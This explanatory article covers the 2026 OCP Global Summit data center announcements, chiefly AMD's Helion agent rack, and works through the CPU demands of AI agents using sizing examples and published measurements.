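# AMD Helion and the Intel and Nvidia data center announcements at the OCP Global Summit 2026

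## What was announced at the summit, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Open Compute Project (OCP) Global Summit is a yearly conference on data center hardware, including servers, racks, networks, power supplies and cooling. The 2026 summit ran from 12 to 15 October at the San Jose McEnery Convention Center in California, according to NVIDIA's event page (2026). *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements*, an article by Martin (2026) in the trade magazine CRN, put attendance at a record 15,000. That number comes from a preview by the research firm 650 Group, so it is better read as an expectation than a count. It is consistent with earlier growth, from over 7,000 participants in 2024 (Zhan and Wu, *OCP Summit highlights rise of AI hardware demand, Intel-AMD x86 alliance*) to more than 11,000 in 2025 (Huang and Hsiao, *Beyond the rack*). The organizer announced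 that the 2026 event had reached "maximum capacity" and that it would turn away anyone without a registration, including people who had already booked their travel.

Martin picked out six announcements, two from each of the three big data center chip companies. (Nvidia is far ahead of the other two in revenue from AI infrastructure.)

- Intel gave details of its D-series GPU, a card for running AI models that carries 480 gigabytes of memory and fits ordinary air-cooled servers.
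- Intel also showed racks from Asus, Gigabyte, Supermicro and other server makers, some of which hold more than 46,000 cores of its Xeon 6+ processors.
- AMD introduced Helion, a reference design for a rack that runs AI agents. Server makers can vary the mix of processors in it to suit a customer.
- AMD showed its first EPYC server processor with an interface for LPDDR, the low-power memory that engineers first developed for phones and laptops.
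- Nvidia released data center software as open source. IT之家's *OCP峰会* (2026) listed four components, which configure switches, stress-test GPU clusters, manage rack firmware and set up bare machines.
- Nvidia contributed rack and compute tray designs from Vera Rubin, its AI computing platform, to OCP, as Patrizio (2026), in *OPC Global Summit*, reported.

Only some of this is hardware customers can order. Intel launched the Xeon 6+ processors over the summer, but the D-series GPU has reached customers only as samples, and Helion is a plan for machines that other companies will build. The list is also one magazine's selection. Vincent (2026), in *OCP 2026*, also covered Meta, Arm and Broadcom, as well as optical networking and connections to the power grid.

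### What OCP is, and what a contribution means

Facebook, now Meta, led the founding of OCP in 2011 so that companies could share designs for data center equipment instead of each paying to invent its own. In a presentation, SNIA (2025), a storage industry association, said OCP had more than 450 members and put sales of OCP-recognized equipment at about $107 billion, up from $27 billion in 2022. Members include the hyperscalers that buy the equipment and the companies that sell it to them. Since 2025 the board has included people from Nvidia, AMD and Arm, so some of the companies that cite OCP standards in their announcements also help govern OCP.

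Much of the week's talk of "open" hardware refers to OCP's contribution process, which Open Compute Project's *How to Contribute* describes. A company that wants to contribute a specification sends an abstract to the leaders of the relevant OCP project, signs a license agreement, writes the specification on an OCP template and presents it to the project group. After revisions, the company presents the final draft to the Steering Committee, where a majority of representatives must approve it. A 30-day opt-out period follows unless the contributor waives it, and then OCP staff publish the specification in a public database.

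The license agreement sets out the contributor's obligations. Under the Open Compute Project (2019) version, the contributor gives everyone a free and permanent copyright license to copy, adapt and build from the document. The contributor also promises not to assert its patents against anyone who builds what the specification describes. This promise covers only products that implement every required part of the specification, and only functions that the specification describes in detail. These limits matter for AI hardware. If a rack specification sets out the rails, the power connection and the coolant couplings, and mentions in passing that each tray holds four GPUs, a rival may copy the rails and couplings but gains no right to copy the GPU. A company that sues others for infringing its own patents on the same specification generally loses the protection.

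Nothing in the agreement obliges the contributor to manufacture the product, sell it or support those who build it. The contributor vouches that the work is original and disclaims other warranties. OCP itself acquires no ownership: Open Compute Project's *Operating Structure and Policy* (2024) leaves all intellectual property with the contributor in perpetuity. (The same policy prefers a newer agreement, which OCP adapted from one by the Open Web Foundation, but still accepts the 2019 one.)

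OCP has some safeguards against designs that exist only on paper. It rejects specifications with no viable route to market, according to Facebook's *ELI5 Open Compute Project* (2021). Open Compute Project's *Amended Contribution Credit Structure* (2020) required a contributor seeking credit for a specification to identify one supplier with a product readily available within 120 days. One supplier is a low bar, and the supplier did not have to be the contributor.

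What it means for a machine to follow an OCP specification also depends on how detailed the specification is. The 2024 policy explains the levels of detail by analogy with housing. A base specification fixes little more than a footprint and a door. A design specification describes a particular kind of house, and a product specification adds the plumbing and wiring, so that different builders produce functionally identical results. Products that comply fully with an approved specification can apply for the OCP Inspired label. The OCP Accepted label also requires the design files to be public. Both labels concern conformity to a specification and to OCP's general principles, such as efficiency and openness, and neither measures speed.

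### The parts of an AI data center

A CPU, or central processing unit, is a general-purpose processor. It runs the operating system, databases and ordinary programs, and it handles code with many if-then branches well. A server CPU has many cores, each able to work on a separate task. Intel's Xeon 6+ has up to 288 cores and draws up to 450 watts.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is more specialized than a CPU. It performs the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which suits language models because they consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. GPUs are the most common kind of accelerator, a chip that specializes in AI arithmetic. They still need CPUs to prepare data and assign work. AI agents, programs in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps, add much more work for the CPUs.

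Data centers use accelerators for training and inference. During training, the system runs huge amounts of text through a model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. A large training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and those GPUs must exchange results constantly. Inference means using the finished model to produce output. The parameters stay fixed, and the model generates its answer one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. Each request takes far less computation than a training run, but users send requests all day, so operators care about the cost per token and how long each user waits.

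Memory often limits inference, because the parameters have to fit in it and the GPU has to read them again for each new token. AMD's Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs, has 31 terabytes of memory and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chips can read it) of 1.7 petabytes per second. Each GPU therefore has roughly 430 gigabytes and 23.6 terabytes per second. A model with 300 billion parameters stored at 8 bits (one byte) each fills 300 gigabytes. One GPU needs about 13 milliseconds to read it all, which limits a single user to fewer than 80 tokens per second, however fast the GPU does the arithmetic. Operators get around this limit partly by serving many users with each read, and many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. But inference speed still depends on memory bandwidth, which is why GPU makers pay for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside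 the processor. LPDDR5X, the current low-power type, is much slower and much cheaper per gigabyte.

A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. Open Rack v3 (ORv3), an OCP standard, defines one that is 21 inches wide and distributes power to all its equipment through a shared metal bar. A scale-up network joins the GPUs within a rack so tightly that software can treat them almost as one large GPU, and a scale-out network links racks across the building.

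Nearly all the electricity a rack draws turns into heat, so racks that draw more power need more cooling. One of the Xeon racks at the summit is designed to draw up to 133 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of a hundred American homes. Removing that much heat from a rack with air is difficult, so designers increasingly pipe liquid to the chips. Patrizio noted that Nvidia's new trays contain no fans. AAP's *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision*, the text of an OCP press release, describes two specifications for still larger loads. Diablo covers power for racks of 100 kilowatts to 1 megawatt, at 400 volts. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Supplying 1 megawatt takes about 21,000 amperes at the 48 volts common in open racks, but 2,500 at 400 volts. Deschutes covers a cooling unit that handles about 2 megawatts of heat and pumps 500 gallons of liquid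 a minute. One unit could serve twenty racks at the bottom of Diablo's range, or two at the top. If the liquid is water, it leaves the racks about 15 degrees Celsius warmer than it entered.

### Why companies announce whole racks

Ten years ago a chip company would announce a chip, and server makers would decide what to build around it. The size of AI models changed that. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each needs a terabyte of memory for the parameters alone, which is more than two Helios GPUs can hold, and serving many users at once takes much more. The model therefore has to be spread over several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results for every token. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Fast electrical links have to be short, so the GPUs must sit close together. This concentrates the heat and requires liquid cooling and heavier power lines. As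 a result, the chip designer ends up making decisions about most of the cabinet.

Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis, described the result as a single accelerator that fills a rack, making the rack the unit of compute. They cited rack-scale systems from Nvidia, Amazon and AMD, and noted that Google's own AI chips worked at this scale before Nvidia's did. Liang (2026), in *OCP 2026 shifts AI competition from chips to rack-scale systems*, saw the same shift across the summit as a whole.

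Helios also benefits AMD commercially because it combines the company's GPUs, CPUs, network chips and software, so each rack sale includes products from four AMD lines. The customer gives up some freedom to choose parts but gets a system that should work sooner. AMD can reduce that loss of choice by publishing the rack as a reference design, a plan that other manufacturers can build, adapt and sell. AMD (2025) argued that this lets server makers and hyperscalers customize the system and deploy it faster. Nvidia had taken a similar step at the 2024 summit, when it gave OCP the designs for the rack and liquid-cooled trays of its GB200 NVL72 system (NVIDIA, 2024).

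### Helios, and why it is not Helion

AMD first showed its Helios rack publicly as a static display at the OCP summit on 14 October 2025. The rack follows Open Rack Wide, a double-width format that Meta had just contributed to OCP. The extra width makes room for the power and cooling that dense AI systems need and gives technicians better access.

AMD launched the rack nine months later, in July 2026, at its own Advancing AI event. AMD (2026) described a rack with 18 trays of four Instinct MI455X GPUs each, 72 in total, and sixth-generation EPYC server CPUs. Its peak speed is 2.9 exaflops, or 2.9 billion billion operations per second, in the 4-bit number format FP4, and 1.4 exaflops in the more precise 8-bit format FP8. AMD intends the rack for training the largest models and for large-scale inference. AMD called the July event a launch, but the announcement gave no shipment date and named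 no customer with a rack in operation, so the launch does not establish that the rack was in production.

AMD also claimed that Helios has 50% more HBM and 15% more peak FP4 speed than Nvidia's rival Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar. AMD's engineers calculated the memory and speed advantages from specifications, and the memory one at least is easy to check. The tokens-per-dollar figure is much less certain. It is an estimate for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with inputs of 32,000 tokens and outputs of 8,000, and it depends on hourly GPU prices that AMD projected. None of the three figures was measured on two running racks.

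Helion, which AMD announced in October 2026, is a separate product from Helios, AMD's GPU rack for training and serving large models. Helion is designed for the work that AI agents do between calls to a model, and its largest version contains CPUs and no GPUs. AMD presents Helion as building on the open approach of Helios, according to Gibson (2026), in *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale*. That description and the similar names make it easy to mistake Helion for a new version of Helios. Helion uses the ORv3 cabinet format, as ServerNews' *AMD «загнала» ИИ-агентов в стойку Helion* (2026) reported, while Helios needs the double-width format. A data center can install Helion racks alone or with Helios racks, according to Killian (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores*.

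## Why do AI agents need so many CPUs?

AMD designed Helion around the claim that AI agents need far more CPU capacity than chatbots do. A chatbot usually answers a question with one call to a model, while an agent also opens files, runs programs and searches for information between calls, mostly on CPUs. Agents therefore do need more CPU capacity, but how much more is much less certain. Researchers have measured some agents that spend 2% of their time using tools and others that spend about 90%.

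### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The agent consists of a language model, which runs on GPUs, and a harness, an ordinary program that runs on a CPU and passes text between the model and its tools. The tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command cannot damage other systems.

| Step | What happens | Where |
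|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness starts a sandbox with a copy of the code, then assembles a prompt from the developer's request and a list of tools | CPU |
| 2 | The model processes the prompt and generates a command to open the relevant files | GPU |
| 3 | The sandbox runs the command, and the harness adds the files' contents to the conversation | CPU |
| 4 | The model processes the new text and generates an edit, plus a command to run the tests | GPU |
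| 5 | The sandbox changes the file, compiles the program and runs the tests | CPU |
| 6 | The model processes the test results and generates either another edit (back to step 5) or a final summary | GPU |

The GPU steps are short partly because the server keeps its intermediate results for the earlier conversation and processes only what is new. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) analyzed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. In the median model call, the server reused results for about 119,000 tokens, processed 875 new ones and generated 214. The average request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, and lasted 4.3 minutes.

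### A sizing example

In an illustrative example, each cycle of the loop takes 2 seconds of model time and 3 seconds of tool time, and one GPU can serve 64 requests at once. Each agent occupies a place on the GPU for 2 seconds out of every 5, so the GPU can support 64 × 5/2 = 160 agents. At any moment, 64 of them are using the model and the other 96 are running tools. If each running tool keeps one core busy, the system needs 96 CPU cores for each GPU.

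More generally, the number of busy cores equals the number of requests the GPU can serve at once, multiplied by tool time and divided by model time. In this example, that is 32 cores for every second of tool time. *SAGA* (2026) reports that tool steps take from 50 milliseconds, for running code locally, to more than 30 seconds, for calls to web services.

| Length of tool step | Agents per GPU | Busy cores per GPU |
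|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 66 | 2 |
| 1 second | 96 | 32 |
| 3 seconds | 160 | 96 |
| 10 seconds | 384 | 320 |
| 30 seconds | 1,024 | 960 |

Faster GPUs raise the demand for CPUs even if the agents do not change, just as slower tools do. If a new GPU halves the model time to 1 second and still serves 64 requests at once, it can support 256 agents, and 192 of them will be running tools.

The example's ratio of tool time to model time is realistic for some uses. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues analyzed, the average step took 11.5 seconds of model time and 16.8 seconds of tool time. The assumption that each tool keeps one core busy is less certain. Some tools can use several cores, but the extra cores may not help much. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded coding tasks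 on an Intel desktop processor, giving a single agent one, four or eight cores. The median time per task, excluding model time, fell from 11.1 seconds with one core to 10.8 with four and 10.7 with eight. On tasks like these, the demand for cores comes from running many agents, because each agent gains little from extra cores.

The more serious problem is that many tools spend much of their time waiting for a disk or a network, and use little of even one core. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software repair tasks with two models. CPU use over a task averaged 13% of one core with the first model and 8% with the second. At those rates 160 agents would keep only 12 to 21 cores busy, compared with 96 in the example, though the agents in the study also spent a smaller share of their time on tools. Agents sometimes used more than one core for a second or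 two, so an operator needs some spare capacity. But agents rarely all peak together, so they can share it. Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, lets each one exceed its reserved CPU capacity, according to *TideSand* (2026).

In the same experiments, memory ran short before cores did. An agent's memory use could peak at 2 to 4 gigabytes, so Zheng and colleagues calculated that a machine with 128 gigabytes could hold 32 to 64 agents if it reserved enough for every peak. That many agents would use less than 36% of its 24 cores. Lighter sandboxes need much less memory: in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), 512 of them used about 5% of the 2 terabytes of system memory on one GPU server. This suggests that the CPUs already in GPU servers could host many simple agents before an operator needs a separate CPU rack, although the result covers only memory,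 not processor time.

### What researchers have measured

An early study of this question, *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), first appeared as *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*. Two of its five authors work for Intel, which sells CPUs. The researchers timed five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a much faster GPU. An agent that answered questions from a large document collection spent 81% to 83% of its time searching the collection on the slower machine, and up to 89% on the faster one. These shares were high partly because the search compared each question with everything in a 115-gigabyte collection. An agent that solved math problems with an online calculator spent only about 12% of its time outside the model on the slower machine, and 23% on the faster one.

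Yuan, Nayak and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026). They ran Claude Code with open models of about 30 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Tools took only 2% to 29% of the time, and the model took the rest. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the difference, because one of the four authors, Souvik Kundu of Intel, also co-wrote the earlier study. The choice of tasks is a better explanation, because none of the five benchmarks centered on an exhaustive document search.

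Coding agents can be compared more closely because more groups have measured them. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model over the internet. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) ran ten agent frameworks, the software developers use to build harnesses, on the same 11 tasks.

| Study | Coding work | Share of time on tools |
|---|---|---|
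| Raj and colleagues | Two sets of programming problems | 25% and 38%; up to 65% with the faster GPU |
| Choi and colleagues | Three benchmarks | 39% on average |
| Hong | 11 repair tasks, ten frameworks | 22% to 43% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 144 repair tasks, two models | 13% to 24%, plus 31% to 48% for starting the sandbox and agent |
| Yuan and colleagues | Two benchmarks, two open models | Up to 18% |
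| Zhu and colleagues | Everyday work by 43 developers | 60% |

The everyday sessions have the highest share, apart from the faster-GPU result, because a few tool calls ran for a very long time. The median call took 0.3 seconds, but the 4% of calls that lasted more than a minute took up 85% of the tool time. Benchmarks may miss long calls like these because their tasks are short and self-contained. However, some slow calls start a second agent or ask the user a question, and the harness's CPU has little to do while it waits.

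The shares in the table are of elapsed time, a poor guide to CPU use. The web search agents that Choi and colleagues tested were among the slowest, but they spent 49% of their time waiting for web services and only 10.5% on local tools. They used 14% of a core on average, compared with 22% for coding and 86% for document retrieval. Not all tools run on CPUs, either. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that other components took about as much time as the language model, or more, in five of ten applications. Their share was highest, at 90%, in an agent that ran machine learning experiments, and its sandboxes contained GPUs.

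The sizing example's prediction that faster models increase the need for cores has better support. Choi and colleagues sent coding tasks to a server at a steady rate and raised the number of cores for tools from two to eight. The extra cores made tasks finish 1.88 times as fast with the model at its normal speed, but only 1.09 times as fast when the model was three times slower, because fewer agents were then running tools at the same moment.

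Some of the CPU work comes from how developers write agent software. On identical tasks, Hong counted 117 new processes per tool call in the MetaGPT framework and three in the CAMEL framework. Developers could reduce this work if CPUs become expensive enough.

### Forecasts of the ratio and the market

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, says the AI industry expects the ratio of accelerators to CPUs to go "from 16:1 to 4:1 and eventually 1:1" (Thomas, 2026, *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*). Su's reported comments include no dates. The ratio counts chips, so the number of CPU cores per accelerator also depends on how many cores each CPU has. With a 288-core processor such as Intel's largest Xeon 6+, each accelerator would have 18 cores at 16:1, 72 at 4:1, and 288 at 1:1.

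In the sizing example, those core counts would be enough for tool steps of about 0.6, 2.3 and 9 seconds. A 4:1 ratio is therefore easy to justify if tools keep their cores busy. A 1:1 ratio would require agents to spend more than 80% of their time on such tools, or models to become several times faster. The example leaves out the CPUs that data centers also need for databases and for feeding data to GPUs.

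AMD expects the server CPU market to grow more than 50% a year and reach about $220 billion by 2030 (Millward, 2026, *AMD Q2 Earnings*). Three months earlier, it had estimated just over $120 billion, and it attributed the increase to agents (Wang, 2026, *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*). AMD expects processors for agent work to make up more than half of the market, according to a Barclays research note described in 李's *1200亿→2200亿美元！AMD重估AI时代CPU*. AMD repeated the $220 billion forecast in early December (东方财富网, 2026, *AMD预计2030年服务器CPU市场规模达2200亿美元 Agentic AI推动需求增长*).

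AMD sells server CPUs and benefits if customers believe this forecast. The forecast also nearly doubled in three months, so it is not very stable. AMD does not expect CPUs to displace accelerators. It forecasts that the market for data center accelerators will reach $1.4 trillion in 2030, more than six times its forecast for CPUs. The GPUs that run the model also remain the main consumers of power in agent systems, according to *KAIROS* (2026).

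Kanishka Chauhan, a senior principal analyst at Gartner, told Thomas that CPUs already handle much of the coordination around model calls. In Chauhan's view, AMD's approach reflects this existing division of work, and the design of AI applications has not fundamentally changed. Demand for CPUs can still rise. The coding agent described above is an ordinary program that calls a model and runs commands, but 160 copies of it can need dozens of cores where a chatbot needs almost none. Chauhan's point counts more against the idea that agents need a new kind of machine. If their tools are ordinary programs, ordinary servers can run them, including servers that companies already own.

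### Shortages, and whether agents caused them

Server CPUs became scarce in the summer of 2026. In July, *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Chinese cloud and internet companies had come under pressure to make long-term supply commitments. Inventec, a large maker of server motherboards, said that month that supply gaps would widen from the third quarter and could reduce shipments (Lee, 2026, *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26*). In August, AMD said its revenue would grow "substantially above" its earlier target of more than 35%, with strong sales of both CPUs and accelerators.

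Companies have several reasons to buy CPUs, so the shortage alone doesn't show how much of the demand comes from AI agents. Many in the industry credit agents, as does the headline of Stokel-Walker (2026), *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*. The broader move from training to inference has also widened server demand beyond accelerators, as Lee (2026) described in *AI shift to inference boosts CPU server demand across the supply chain*. Companies are also replacing old machines to save power and space. Dell promotes a server that can do the work of 13 older ones, according to Faye (2026) in *Server consolidation gets new life as agentic AI strains CPUs*. A month after the summit, Anthony (2026), in *Business development in the agentic AI era puts CPUs first*, listed both agents and power limits as influences on companies' plans to replace servers.

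Parts other than CPUs are also in short supply. In *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here’s how to cope*, Desmond (2026) blamed hyperscalers for shortages of all kinds of data center equipment. In November, TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* reported waits of up to 30 months for some circuit boards. Agents running tools cannot fully explain a shortage that extends to circuit boards. Buyers who expect long waits may also order early or buy more than they need, which makes demand look larger than it is.

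Records of actual CPU use are better evidence, but few are public. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) examined activity on FASRC, a research cluster at Harvard, and attributed 29.1% of CPU core-hours and an even larger share of GPU-hours, 42.7%, to agents. Those are large shares for software that few researchers used two years earlier. However, they include jobs that agents submitted for researchers, who might otherwise have submitted many of them by hand. A hyperscaler's records would be better evidence about the overall market, since hyperscalers buy far more processors than universities do.

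## What is AMD Helion, and how is it built?

Helion is AMD's design for a rack that runs AI agents. Server makers can build it in many configurations, with air or liquid cooling. Gibson reported that AMD gave two examples in its 12 October announcement: a CPU-only rack for hyperscalers, and an all-in-one rack for companies that want to run agents and models in the same cabinet.

| | CPU-only rack | All-in-one rack |
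|---|---|---|
| Intended customers | Hyperscalers | Other companies |
| CPUs | Up to 128 EPYC processors with 256 cores each | EPYC processors of several sizes |
| GPUs | None | Up to 16 Instinct MI350P cards |
| Peak AI speed | Not applicable | 74 petaflops |
| Where the model runs | In other racks | In the same rack or in the cloud |

*AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a single rack with up to 32,768 cores and 16 GPUs, but those maximums come from two different examples.

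The cabinet is 44 open units tall, according to ServerNews. An open unit is 48 millimeters, so it has about 2.1 meters of vertical space for equipment. The rack is roughly 24 inches wide on the outside, half the width of Helios, as Killian noted.

### The CPU-only rack

The CPU-only rack reaches 32,768 cores with 128 processors of 256 cores each. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* identified the processor as the EPYC 9996, from AMD's sixth generation of server CPUs, code-named Venice. Each core can work on two threads, or streams of instructions, so a full rack can run 65,536 of them. The second thread shares the core's hardware with the first and adds much less speed than another core would, but it is still useful for agents because their tools often wait for a disk or a network.

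The processor has 16 memory channels. Each can make up to 12,800 million transfers per second, according to an AMD architecture white paper (2026). At 8 bytes per transfer, the processor's total memory bandwidth is about 1.6 terabytes per second, or 6.4 gigabytes per second for each core. A single GPU in AMD's Helios rack reads its memory more than ten times as fast as the whole processor, so the model itself belongs on GPUs.

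Memory capacity may matter more for agents than memory speed. Zheng and colleagues measured peak memory use of 2 to 4 gigabytes for one coding agent. A rack that hosted one such agent per core and reserved enough memory for every peak would need 66 to 131 terabytes. That is two to four times the GPU memory in a Helios rack, though it would be a cheaper kind of memory.

AMD's October slides gave no figures for power or cooling, as Udinmwen pointed out, but the rack's minimum power draw can be estimated from its processors. The 256-core chips come in 400-watt and 600-watt versions, according to HardverFokusz's *AMD Helion: Zen-6 alapú CPU-rack érkezik* (2026), so a full set of 128 would draw 51 or 77 kilowatts before any memory, storage or networking.

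A month later, EconoTimes' *AMD's Helion Range Has More Than 10 Certified Rack Models* (2026) put the CPU racks at about 120 kilowatts with liquid cooling and 60 with air, but gave no source for these figures. The 120-kilowatt figure is plausible because, with 600-watt processors, it leaves about 340 watts per processor for everything else in the rack.

The second figure seems too low for a full rack. Even with the 400-watt version, 60 kilowatts would leave only 69 watts per processor for everything else, and 16 memory modules alone can use more than that. An air-cooled rack therefore probably holds fewer processors. If the other parts still take 340 watts per processor, 60 kilowatts is enough for 64 of the 600-watt chips or 81 of the 400-watt ones. That would be 16,384 or about 20,700 cores, so the headline number of cores may not apply to both kinds of cooling.

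AMD claims that Helion lets customers run agents in the IT infrastructure they already have. This is easier to believe of a smaller configuration than of a 60-kilowatt rack in a 21-inch format. Many company data centers were built for 19-inch cabinets and 10 kilowatts or less per rack, so they would need new power lines and stronger cooling for the larger rack.

A product comparison from AMD (2026) lists the EPYC 9996 at $14,904 each in orders of 1,000. At that price, the processors for one full rack cost $1.9 million, or about $58 per core. Hyperscalers usually negotiate discounts, but they also have to buy the memory, boards, network cards and cabinet. The full rack has 32,768 cores, but HPE had already presented one with 81,920 Venice cores, according to a ServeTheHome headline.

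### The all-in-one rack and the MI350P

The all-in-one rack contains three kinds of server, which AMD calls nodes. EPYC nodes run the agents, GPU nodes run the models, and general-purpose nodes can run the databases and business software that the agents use. HardverFokusz reported that this version accepts more types of processor than the CPU-only rack. Some use SP7, the socket for AMD's largest chips, and others use the smaller SP8. StorageReview's *Giga Computing Debuts Its First EPYC 9006 Servers* (2026) described SP8 as the option for databases, virtual machines and sites that need to save power. The rack also accepts Venice-X, a version of the processor with extra cache, the small and very fast memory on the chip.

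The GPU is the Instinct MI350P, an air-cooled card that AMD designed to add AI capacity to existing infrastructure, according to the analyst firm NAND Research. AMD quotes 74 petaflops for the rack, or about 4.6 petaflops for each of its 16 cards. That is half the peak FP4 speed of the MI350X, a larger GPU in the same series, which reaches 9.2 petaflops. The rack figure is therefore almost certainly the combined FP4 peak of the 16 cards, and the more precise FP8 format would give about half as much. Helios reaches 2.9 exaflops in FP4, 39 times the 74 petaflops quoted for this rack.

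If the MI350P is half an MI350X in other respects too, it has 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) says one card can run a model with up to 260 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, those parameters take up 130 gigabytes, which is consistent with the memory estimate.

A model of that size would fit, but it would leave only 14 gigabytes for the intermediate results that the server stores for each conversation, and long agent sessions can use that up quickly. Reading all the parameters would take about 33 milliseconds, so a model that needs every parameter for every token could generate at most about 30 tokens per second for one user. A company would do better to run a smaller model on each card or spread a large one over several cards.

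Power is harder to estimate. Nvidia's H200 NVL, a card of similar capacity that AMD uses for comparison, draws up to 600 watts. At that rate, the 16 GPUs would draw just under 10 kilowatts, far less than the processors in a full CPU-only rack.

AMD claims that the MI350P produces up to 4.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar as the H200 NVL. NAND Research traced the figure to AMD's internal testing with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The comparison favors AMD because the H200 NVL dates from 2024 and Nvidia has since introduced much faster chips. The H200 NVL also has no hardware for FP4 arithmetic, so a test in that format would put it at a further disadvantage. The per-dollar result depends on the prices AMD assumed as well as on speed.

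The sizing example from the discussion of CPU demand gives a rough estimate of how many agents the rack could support and how many cores it would need. In that example, each tool step kept one core busy for 3 seconds, and each GPU supported 160 agents and needed 96 cores. Sixteen GPUs would support 2,560 agents and need 1,536 cores, or only six of AMD's largest processors. The example assumed that one GPU can serve 64 requests at once. An MI350P running a large model might serve far fewer, in which case the rack would support fewer agents and need fewer cores.

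### How the token router works

Helion includes a token router, which selects the model that answers each request from an agent. Despite its name, it routes whole requests, not single tokens. Thomas reported that it lets companies combine open models inside the rack with frontier models, the most capable ones, in the cloud. Published descriptions don't include the rules for choosing between models, so the following example is only an illustration.

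Suppose a bank employee asks an agent why last night's report on overdue loans shows the wrong total. The agent's harness, running on one of the EPYC nodes, sends its first prompt to the router. The prompt contains customer records, which the bank does not allow outside its building, so the router passes it to an open model on the MI350P cards. The model generates a database query, and the harness runs it on a CPU and sends the results back to the same model.

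After several rounds, the agent traces the error to an old program that calculates interest. The local model proposes two corrections, but both fail the program's tests. The harness then prepares a new request with the code and test results but no customer records, and marks it as difficult. The router sends this request over the internet to a frontier model. When the answer returns, the harness tests the new code inside the rack, where the customer records have remained.

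The arrangement can save money if the local model handles enough of the work. AMD cut its token costs by 43% by routing requests between local and frontier models, according to Fierce Network. If local tokens cost a fifth as much as frontier ones, AMD would have had to move requests that made up 54% of its original bill to local models to save that much. A company with harder tasks, or with too little work to keep its GPUs busy, would save less. The saving also disappears if the local model fails so often that the agent has to repeat its work.

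Switching models mid-task has a less obvious drawback, because the new model cannot reuse the intermediate results the server stored for the earlier conversation. At the median call in the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues analyzed, the new model would have to process nearly 120,000 tokens from the start.

At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, that call would cost about 60 cents. Staying with the same cloud model would cost about 6 cents if the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for reused text. A router that chooses a model for each request separately could raise the bill even if it picks the cheapest model every time. It makes more sense to choose a model for a whole task, or to start a short new conversation when changing models, as the bank's harness did.

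### Should agents have a separate rack?

AMD intends the CPU-only rack to connect to models that run elsewhere. Thomas quoted Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester as well as the Omdia and Gartner analysts. In Thomas's summary of their views, separating agents from models could keep accelerators busier, but the demands on the network could complicate deployment and use up some of the savings.

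The benefit is clearest in a system with too few CPU cores. A Helios tray has one CPU for four GPUs. If that CPU has 96 cores, all free to run tools, each GPU has 24. If each tool step takes 3 seconds, those 24 cores can finish 8 steps per second. The GPU in the sizing example could handle 32 model calls per second, so it would run at a quarter of its capacity while agents waited for their tools.

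At AMD's list price, the processors needed to add the missing 72 cores per GPU would cost about $4,200. Even with the cost of memory and the rest of the server, that is probably a good purchase if it quadruples the output of a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars. A separate rack lets the operator add CPUs without buying more GPUs, and replace the two at different times. It also keeps the code that agents run, some of it untrustworthy, on different machines from the model.

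But the argument depends on each tool keeping a core busy. At the much lower CPU use that Zheng and colleagues measured, the 24 cores already beside each GPU would be enough for all 160 agents. An operator with agents like these would gain little from a separate rack, though one whose agents compile large programs or search document collections might gain a lot. Buyers can tell which group they are in by measuring CPU use on their current servers before ordering.

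The network is less of a concern than the analysts suggest, at least where agents and models exchange only text. In the sizing example, a full CPU-only rack could serve about 340 GPUs, or nearly five Helios racks, and run some 54,000 agents. Each agent calls the model every 5 seconds, which makes about 10,800 calls per second. If the harness sends the entire conversation with every call, and the conversation is as long as in the developers' sessions (120,000 tokens of about 4 bytes each), the traffic totals about 41 gigabits per second, compared with the 800 gigabits per second that a single network card of the kind AMD uses in Helios can carry.

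Delay is not much of an obstacle either. A round trip between racks in the same building usually takes less than a millisecond. Those developers' average request involves 8.8 model calls, so the total delay is less than a hundredth of a second. Even if the models were across the country, with a round trip of 70 milliseconds, the delay would be 0.6 seconds.

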